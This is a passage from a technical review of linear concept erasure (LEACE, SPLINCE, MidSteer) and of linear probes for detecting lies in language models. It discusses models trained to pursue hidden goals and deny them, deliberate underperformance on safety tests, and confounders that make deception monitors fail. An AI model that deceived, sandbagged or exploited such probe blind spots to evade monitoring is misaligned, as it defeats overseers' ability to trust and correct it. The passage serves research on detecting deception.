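| LEACE | (13, 1.5) | (11, 2.5) | 3.75 |

All three erase the concept perfectly. Most of the gain over plain projection comes from the mean. The covariance adds only a little more because the two variances in this example, 4 and 1, are fairly close.

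The formula contains three estimates from reference data ($S$, $m$ and $d$), and an error in each has a different effect.

### A wrong covariance disturbs more

Replace $S^{-1}$ with any other positive definite matrix $M$, and $Pd$ is still zero. The concept is gone from the fitting data even if $M$ came from entirely unrelated text. What changes is the damage to everything else. Writing $w = Md$ for the direction that reads the activation, the average squared change is

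$$\lVert d\rVert^2\,\frac{w^\top S\,w}{(w\cdot d)^2} .$$

Apart from an additive constant, the mean squared change caused by erasure is $\lVert d\rVert^2$ divided by Fisher's ratio, so the best linear detector also gives the eraser that changes the data least. With $d$ = (1, 1), within-class variances of 100 and 1, and classes of equal size, the change is 2.5 when the eraser uses the correct covariance, 51 when it ignores covariance, and 197 when the two variances are swapped.

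*LEACE* measures this damage in language models by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so an eraser fitted on the unedited model might not match the edited activations. The paper therefore fits the erasers in order, each on activations that have already passed through the earlier ones. It uses about 4 million tokens from the models' pretraining data (or a replication of it) to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte for LEACE and for an older method called SAL, which projects at right angles to the class differences and ignores both the covariance and the mean.

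| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. After SAL, every one of these models scored worse than that. Anyone who used SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the covariance rather than the mean.

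LEACE can lengthen an activation, which plain projection never does. At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. This can be fixed by blending the LEACE matrix with the projection matrix until the total variance is no larger than before. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send $d$ to zero.

### A wrong mean steers the model

If the eraser uses a mean $m'$ instead of $m$, the result is

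$$r(x) + d\,\frac{w\cdot(m'-m)}{w\cdot d} .$$

The second term is the same for every text, so a probe can't use it to detect the concept, which stays erased. But the term is a multiple of $d$, which makes it a steering vector for the concept the edit was supposed to remove. Plain projection is the case $m' = 0$. In the toy example it adds $-4.9\,d$, so it erases dishonesty but also pushes every answer towards honesty by almost five times the distance between the groups, well past the honest group.

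Erasure gives every activation the same score along the erased direction. After LEACE, this is the mean's score along $w$. After plain projection it is 0, whereas the original answers in the toy example scored between 17 and 32 along (2, 1). Later layers may never have received such a value in training. Setting massive activations to zero, which made several models collapse, is an extreme example.

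The right mean isn't entirely obvious either, because its position between the two classes depends on how many examples of each the reference data contain. With equal numbers, an erased answer in the toy example is halfway between honest and dishonest. If only a tenth of the reference answers are dishonest, the mean is (10.2, 2.1), and erased answers look much more like honest ones.

LEACE also uses the other coordinates to replace what it removes. *LEACE* gives an example in which $x_1$ and the label are independent and each equals 1 or −1, while $x_2$ is their sum. All the information about the label is in $x_2$. An orthogonal projection sets $x_2$ to 0, but LEACE sets it to $x_1$, the best guess of $x_2$ without the label's contribution. This reduces the average squared change from 2 to 1.

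### A wrong direction leaves the concept readable

An error in $d$ is the only one of the three that defeats the erasure. A confounded contrast set can cause it, and so can a small sample or a change of domain. If the classes actually differ by $c$ in the data where the eraser is used, the difference that remains afterwards is

$$c - d\,\frac{w\cdot c}{w\cdot d} .$$

In this example, an eraser is fitted with $d$ = (1, 1), but in a new domain the concept lies along only one coordinate, with the same variances as before. The last column gives the discriminability index of the best linear probe trained in the new domain, before and after erasure.

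| Variances | Concept in the new domain | Remaining difference | Length kept | Best probe's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.99, −0.01) | 99% | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 71% | 1.00 → 0.71 |
| (100, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.99, 0.01) | 99% | 1.00 → 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 71% | 1.00 → 0.71 |

In the first row, the eraser leaves the concept almost unchanged because it reads activations along (0.01, 1), which almost ignores the coordinate that now carries the difference. The difference that remains in the third row is just as long, but it has moved onto the noisy coordinate, where it is much harder to detect. So the covariance, which was irrelevant to erasure on the fitting data, partly determines how well the erasure works in a new domain. When the variances are unequal, the eraser works well if the concept stays on the quiet coordinates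 and badly if it moves to the noisy ones.

(The minus signs matter if the model is frozen. In the third row, a later layer that reads the first coordinate now receives a difference that wasn't there before.)

### Projection steering as a special case

Many people who steer models by projection use neither a mean nor a covariance. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that this plain projection is the same as LEACE when the data have a mean of zero and a covariance equal to the identity matrix. In the binary form, setting $m = 0$ and $S = I$ turns the LEACE formula into plain projection. The two also agree under the slightly weaker condition that $d$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and at right angles to $m$. Since real models have offsets and unequal variances, the theorem is better read as a list of what plain projection assumes than as a reason to use it.

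Their method estimates the three quantities from different data. The covariance comes from 50,000 prompts, which the paper describes only as broad and unrelated to the concepts. The concept terms come from last-token activations on a sample of 1,000 written prompts, such as "How did horses evolve from their early ancestors?" Mixing sources is less of a problem than it sounds, because LEACE's proof uses the covariance only to measure disturbance. An eraser with a covariance and mean from broad prompts is therefore the one that changes activations on broad prompts least. Those are probably the activations a safety edit most needs to preserve.

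Gaintseva and colleagues also varied the number of covariance prompts from 100 to 20,000 in Llama-2-7B and found little change in the results beyond about 5,000. They did not test whether 5,000 prompts of another kind, such as code or long conversations, would give the same results.

In the erasure experiment, the output of every attention layer was edited. The model was then asked about the erased concept and about unrelated ones, and another model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each concept appeared in the answers. The table shows the results for erasing the concept of horses. An edit strength of 1 is exact erasure, and higher strengths overshoot.

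| Model and strength | Plain projection: horses | Plain projection: cows | LEACE: horses | LEACE: cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 |

In Qwen, LEACE at strength 3 nearly eliminated horses and left cows intact, while plain projection damaged both. In Llama, neither method removed horses without also removing most of the cows. More surprisingly, exact erasure did almost nothing in either model, probably because the word "horse" is still in the prompt and its embedding reaches later layers through the residual stream, bypassing the edited attention outputs.

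### Replacing one concept with another

An edit can also put a different concept in the place of the one it removes. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the activations with the labels of the two concepts. MidSteer's edit for a single pair is

$$r(x) = x + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^\top S^{-1}(x-m)}{c_1^\top S^{-1}c_1} .$$

The formula measures how much of the old concept is present, removes it and adds the new one in proportion. If $c_2 = 0$, it reduces to LEACE. Doubling LEACE's subtraction instead reflects activations to the other side of the mean, but this swaps the concepts in both directions. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this method to turn horses into motorcycles, it also turned motorcycles into horses.

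They applied the same methods to a safety problem, replacing toxicity with helpfulness. The prompts were text openings from a public collection, chosen because they tend to elicit toxic continuations, and automatic classifiers scored the results. These are the scores at the highest strength, 5.

| Method | Llama-2-7B toxicity | Llama-2-7B helpfulness | Llama-2-7B unrelated concepts (0–10) | Qwen2.5-14B toxicity |
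|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 0.265 |
| Plain projection | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.239 |
| Doubled LEACE | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.244 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.256 |

In Llama, MidSteer cut toxicity by about a quarter without measurably harming helpfulness or unrelated concepts, while plain projection severely damaged the model without making it less toxic. MidSteer's advantage over doubled LEACE disappeared in Qwen. MidSteer also increased toxicity at some strengths, slightly in Llama at strength 1 and in Qwen at strengths 1 to 3. These results therefore support using the covariance and mean more strongly than they support this particular way of switching concepts.

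### Keeping what a task needs

Concepts overlap, so erasing one can damage another. In a collection of biographies where most professors are men, the difference in means for gender contains part of the direction for "professor", so erasing gender also removes some information about profession.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to deal with this. If $d_z$ is the difference in means for the concept and $d_y$ the one for the task, their method, SPLINCE (first called SPLICE), finds the smallest edit with

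$$P d_z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P d_y = d_y .$$

Suppose the variances are equal, $d_z$ = (1, 1) and $d_y$ = (1, 0). LEACE changes the task difference $d_y$ to (0.5, −0.5), as in the second row of the new-domain table. SPLINCE maps every activation $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, which sends $d_z$ to zero and leaves $d_y$ unchanged. Its average squared change to the activations is twice that of LEACE.

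Holstege and colleagues also prove that any two erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights. The classifier can undo any other changes the erasers made. The choice of eraser matters when the classifier has such a penalty, or when the later layers are frozen, as they are in a language model.

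To test the frozen case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured the odds of the models producing "he" rather than "she" after sentences about people's jobs. They wanted to erase stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (waitresses are women). Each figure is the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a job's stereotype or factual score rises by one, so 1 means the score has no effect.

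| Model | Score | Unchanged | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

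All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect. SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but it also changed the size of the factual effect, raising it by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowering it by nearly a third in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't preserve behaviour. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, which Holstege and colleagues connect to the larger changes it makes.

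Another way to protect useful information is to erase less. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) want to remove what a medical model's activations share with a set of features chosen by experts. Exact erasure removes every direction with any covariance, however weak. In their worked example, four features have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 with the expert features, and exact erasure deletes all four. Their method removes only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the last two. This deliberately gives up guardedness. They also freeze the mean and the removal matrix after one pass over the training data, so that the edit to one patient's record doesn't depend on the other records in its batch.

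### Tests outside the fitting data

Holstege and colleagues' classification experiments test one kind of shift, a change in how concepts co-occur. In their training sets, being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees, while in the test set the two were unrelated. They did the same with toxicity and language in online comments. The stronger the correlation in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on the test set, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. Because the kind of text stayed the same, the experiments don't test a change in where a concept lies in the model's representations.

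*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove unwanted properties from document embeddings, the vectors that search engines compare. Erasing language from summaries of Swiss court cases made it easier to find the same case in another language in every comparison except one, where the search was already perfect. The paper then applies erasers fitted on one domain to benchmarks from others, to check whether erasure damages general-purpose embeddings. This check is useful, but an eraser could pass it and still leave the concept readable in the new domain, as in the first row of the new-domain table. Training a fresh probe for the concept on erased activations from the new domain would test this directly.

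Even within the original data, the guarantee holds only for the pool as a whole. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested a classifier that predicts profession from them. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased data raised the gap to 0.158. Erasure had made the average representations of men and women identical across all biographies, but the averages for male and female nurses, for example, could still differ, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

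### What a nonlinear predictor can still recover

Two classes with equal means can differ in other ways. If one has a variance of 1 along some direction and the other has a variance of 4, the squared distance from the mean helps tell them apart, and a language model's later layers can compute something like it.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends LEACE, a linear method, to a quadratic one that gives every class the same covariance as well as the same mean. The paper tests both methods by training image classifiers on the edited pictures. Linear erasure slowed learning in every network tested. Quadratic erasure usually slowed simple networks more, but in two modern designs the error suddenly dropped after about 16 passes through the data, and they ended up classifying the edited pictures better than networks trained on the originals. This happened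 because matching the covariances requires a different transformation for each class, and each transformation leaves a trace that a capable network can learn to recognise and use to identify the class.

Applying the same transformation to every class avoids this, but removes only part of the quadratic information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the trade-off adjustable by projecting onto fewer dimensions. It finds that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the number of dimensions falls, but dropping each dimension also removes other information.

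## Probe training data: what lie and deception detectors learn

Monitoring usually relies on a single linear probe, whereas concept erasure has to block every linear predictor. Researchers train the probe on examples they can label, then apply it to behaviour they haven't seen. The training examples determine which of several correlated properties the probe detects. Models rarely lie unprompted in experiments, so researchers usually get examples of lies by telling models to lie.

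### The instruction-pair probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced an influential recipe, which the detector of Natarajan and colleagues, described at the start, follows closely. In both, a logistic regression learns to predict whether an inserted statement followed an honest or a dishonest instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert true statements.

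Both versions ignore the last five tokens of the statement. In the copy, this hides whether the statement is true. It probably also helps in both versions because a model that makes a true statement when told to lie has disobeyed, so by the end of the sentence the "deceptive" example contains no deception. At "The blue whale is the", the model could still be about to lie.

The results were surprisingly good for a probe trained on simple facts. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests of strategic deception, in which models concealed insider trading, for example, or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. (The original paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting the way the released code set the threshold.)

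The probe also raises false alarms on honest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that it responds partly to whether a scenario relates to deception, and Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged a lot of innocent fiction. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

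### An instruction to lie is not a lie

The label in these training data records which instruction the model received. How often that matches whether the model lied is easy to calculate. Suppose that the model writes its own answers, that half of them come under each instruction, and that the deceptive instruction always asks for a lie. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share

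$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of the examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, derives this formula and measures the rates in a simple game. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so $\gamma$ was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% of the time under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, which gives 0.785. When the deceptive instruction was only a hint, Gemma lied 4% of the time and $\gamma$ was 0.519, so the instruction label was nearly useless as a label for lies.

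If the model follows every instruction to lie or tell the truth, lies and instructions to lie always occur together in the training data, so the data can't show which of the two a probe has learned to detect.

In the instruction-pair recipe, the model doesn't write the answers, so the training data contain no lies. Jayabahu copied this set-up with inserted answers that revealed nothing about the fact in question, and none of them was a lie. A probe still told the two instructions apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when its test examples came from the same episodes as its training examples, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the episodes and the wording of the instructions were new.

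*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test set followed an instruction to deceive. The detector separated those lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it barely detected the lies that the models told without being instructed to.

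This doesn't show in the headline scores because few of the lies were spontaneous (271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger). The AUROC for a mixed group of lies is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how many lies of that kind there are. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would therefore score 0.95 and 0.98 on these test sets, almost exactly what the paper reports.

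### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. They measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, then repeated the sweep on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
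| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of what the model says. A simpler explanation is that, as in any matched pair, the shared statement mostly cancels and the difference between the instructions remains. That difference would dominate what the probes learn even if the instructions changed only the model's tone.

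The 2.5% also covers only a narrow range of training data. The researchers compared the original facts with 11 alternatives, including causal chains, negations, numerical claims and one set that contained no statement at all. None of the alternatives was a conversation or a record of an agent at work. The result is a good reason not to spend time collecting more facts for this recipe, but it doesn't show that training data matter little in general.

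### The best pair for each kind of deception

If the instruction matters so much, each kind of deception may need its own. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an instruction pair for each of 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. It also wrote seven control pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and 34 pairs that only varied the wording of the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Natarajan and colleagues tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own answers.

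The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on a small validation set drawn from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted pairs separately for each dataset gave 0.797. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Default pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
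| Sticking to a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because the default probe, which scored 0.374, usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign alone would raise the score to 0.626.

The 0.797 is a ceiling because Natarajan and colleagues ran all 16 probes on each dataset and reported the highest score. Someone monitoring a deployed model has no labelled scores to use in choosing a probe. The highest of 16 noisy scores is also partly luck, though not mainly so here. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

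This ceiling applies only to these 16 pairs. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a linear probe could separate honest from deceptive answers in nearly every dataset, and training on the instruction pairs mostly produced the wrong direction. The probes trained on each dataset could also rely on its quirks, so their high AUROC doesn't show that a single direction for deception exists. Anyone with enough labelled examples to choose the best pair reliably might do better to train a probe directly on those examples.

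A realistic test requires choosing the instruction pair in advance. For each of 16 kinds of deception, the researchers prompted the model either to engage in it or not, using different wording from the training instructions. The probe trained on the matching pair beat the default probe in 12 cases and was among the top three in eight. Its AUROC was at least 0.989 on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many other probes also did well on these. The test is easy for instruction-pair probes because an instruction determines the label, as in training.

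The probes also overlap a good deal. Scores from those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six probes may all use the same direction. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training sets from this study on a range of other models, median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

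### Perfect transfer from a shared template

A probe that works on subjects absent from its training data seems to have learned something general. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained three probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one each for geography, science and history, using 12 facts per subject. Each probe separated lies from honest answers in the other two subjects with an AUROC of 1.000.

But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer from a short, direct question. A probe that detected the game would also score 1.000, as Nyoma acknowledges. Two other results fit this explanation. First, the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer. That is unsurprising if the cue was in the wording, but would be surprising if the model needed several layers to work out that it was lying. Second, when Nyoma added the direction to activations for questions that the model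 normally answers correctly, the output drifted into fantasy, with "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. None of the eight answers was a plausible lie, and a direction that represented playing a fiction game would have the same effect. Nyoma instead concludes that deception can be detected from activations but not induced by changing them.

Nyoma then changed the template to one describing a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. To compare models with different activation spaces, Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one template and one model family, then tested on the other template and another family, had a mean AUROC of 0.821. This is the best evidence in the paper for a shared signal, though both templates still present the lie as part of a game.

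Length is also a confounder because the prompts for lies were longer. To control for this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated filler. After padding, a probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 in four other languages, but the score for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 with a single template fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it's unclear whether the original result depended on length or the control failed.

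*Rift* also proposes a detector that needs no labels. It takes the matrix of a text's activations and computes

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values in decreasing order, so a high score means that eight directions capture the activations poorly. The comparison is clever. One version of GPT-2 learned the right answers and gave wrong ones only after a trigger word, while another learned only the wrong answers. Both gave the same false answers, but the first scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high, which Nyoma attributes to conflict between what the model knows and what it says.

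The trigger word weakens that interpretation because its extra tokens could account for much of the gap in short prompts. A text of eight tokens scores exactly 0 on this measure, and each further token can raise the score. In a later experiment with Qwen, padding the prompts reduced the ratio between lies and honest answers from 1.49 to 1.33. But the padding was repeated filler, which is easy to compress, so it may raise the score less than the same number of ordinary words would.

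### Role-play and three confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. In the first, three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) played 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a persona and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses in total. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the persona.

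In this form, the label can be predicted from the system prompt alone, as in an instruction pair. The researchers therefore made a second version, the shared-prompt test, in which both the true and the false answer follow the persona's prompt. Three further tests each separate truth from one possible confounder.

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the recorded answers are wrong. It then considers a wrong answer to the next question far more likely than the right one.
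- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The true answer contradicts her belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

For Llama 3.3 70B, the table gives the probability that each probe ranks a true answer above a false one. The rows describe the earlier probes by their training data. The first two are versions of the same truth probe, without the covariance correction.

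| Training data | Role-play, own prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pair (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Earlier instruction pair, fitted with PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
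| Stories with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes against no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes against no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
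| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored reasonably well when each answer kept its own prompt. When both answers shared one prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the "Did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues fell below chance. The same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when the shared prompt was the ordinary assistant's instead, so inserted text wasn't the main cause of the drop.

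The score of 0.032 on the compliance test means that the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets first, so on this test it detected obedience very well. The one earlier probe with a high score on this test seems to have its direction reversed, since it scored 0.196 and 0.000 on other tests.

### Adding counterexamples

The new probe is trained on the same true and false statements as the first two rows, in plain and negated form, and on yes/no questions with a system prompt that tells the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might say always to answer "No" before a question whose answer is "Yes". The training data include both answers to these questions, labelled by whether they are correct. The correct answer violates the instruction and is unlikely.

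A toy calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while compliance adds (0, 3) and disobedience adds (0, −3). If the true answers in the training data all comply and the false ones all disobey, the difference in means is (2, 6). On the compliance test, true answers are at (1, −3) and score −16, while false ones score 16, so the AUROC is 0. With equal numbers of ordinary examples and counterexamples in the training data, the compliance terms cancel and the direction becomes (2, 0), which gives an AUROC of 1.

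A few counterexamples aren't enough to correct a difference in means. Even if they make up a third of the data, the direction is (2, 2), and true answers among the counterexamples still score lower than false ones. Logistic regression works better because it has to weight the first coordinate more than three times as heavily as the second to classify the counterexamples correctly. The new probe uses logistic regression, and counterexamples make up a third of its training data.

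Von Klinski and colleagues also built up the new probe one change at a time, using the same two topics throughout.

| Probe | Role-play, own prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, read at their last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Counterexamples added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

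The last row shows directly that training data determine what a probe detects. Changing only the training examples raised the score on the compliance test from near 0 to 1.

The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data with these confounders in mind. The role-play results are stronger evidence, although truthful responses are also less compliant and less likely under the shared prompt.

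The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on both role-play tests in all three models. It scored lower in some cases, mostly with fictional personas, such as 0.693 for a British wizard in Gemma 3 under a shared prompt. Doing well on the confounder tests also doesn't guarantee that a probe is reliable. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of those tests but scored 0.171 under a shared prompt, so some other confounder, not yet identified, must be affecting it.

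### Targeted probes or one general probe

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. To do this, organisations need to know the kind in advance and have an instruction that puts the model into the same state as real deception does. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an instruction to conceal information may not produce the same activations as a model's own decision to conceal it, and nobody can check this without examples of such decisions.

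Results from an AI agent give some support for specialised probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran a Gemini agent's records through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. A probe for falsification alone had an AUROC of 0.979, while a combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had 0.943. The combined task may be harder, so this difference doesn't show that specialising helped. Running a separate probe for each threat can also increase false alarms. Sixteen probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag up to 16% of them.

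The alternative is a single training set in which truth varies independently of its confounders. To build one, researchers need to know the confounders and have labelled examples in which each one differs from the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer is always the one the model should report. A Gemma model learned through rewards to deceive every rival. A probe trained only on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Adding labelled conversations with rivals to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.000.

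A reader could easily mistake a near-zero score like that for evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth, when the probe had only learned to detect the expected answer. The fix used about twice as many training examples, so variety may not explain all of the gain. It also required labelled examples of that kind of deception, which won't be available to someone monitoring a model whose deception has never been detected.

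Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, get around the shortage by collecting falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as a tool result, so anyone can check them. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including games, role-play and long conversations. In most of them, the model gives an answer and then says whether it was accurate. The label depends on whether that second statement is honest. All four combinations of honest and dishonest occur, so the honesty of the first answer doesn't reveal the label. The researchers also balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and included text from other sources so that a probe couldn't use the model's own style as a shortcut.

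Probes trained on these data detected agents' secret side tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and performance was still improving when the training set reached its full size. However, each smaller sample drew equally on all 28 families, so the trend shows that more examples help when variety is held constant, while the effect of variety remains untested.

The harder test used models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, on which earlier detectors had done badly. Cooney and colleagues found that the instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on such models, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models. Seven of the eight came from Cooney's group.

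Besides using different training data, the new probes read more layers and were applied after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" after such a question gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the question rather than from the training data.

One of the eight models secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe detected the model's denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the AUROC for the same denials was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classified most of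 these denials as sincere, but it therefore failed to reveal the model's goal.

Broader data also can't settle what should count as a lie. Natarajan and colleagues treat alarms about fiction and harmless role-play as errors. Von Klinski and colleagues want an alarm whenever a persona states a falsehood, because it could mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role. If a user asks a model to answer as a flat-earther and it says the Earth is flat, an alarm would be an error for Natarajan and colleagues but correct for Von Klinski and colleagues.

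## New domains: shifted scores, rotated directions and thresholds

Even a probe trained on carefully balanced data has to work on text that its developers never collected. Users write longer prompts, conversations change topic, and companies replace their models every few months. All these domain shifts affect a linear probe through three kinds of change in the activations: their mean moves, their covariance changes, or the concept's direction rotates.

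### What each change does to a linear score

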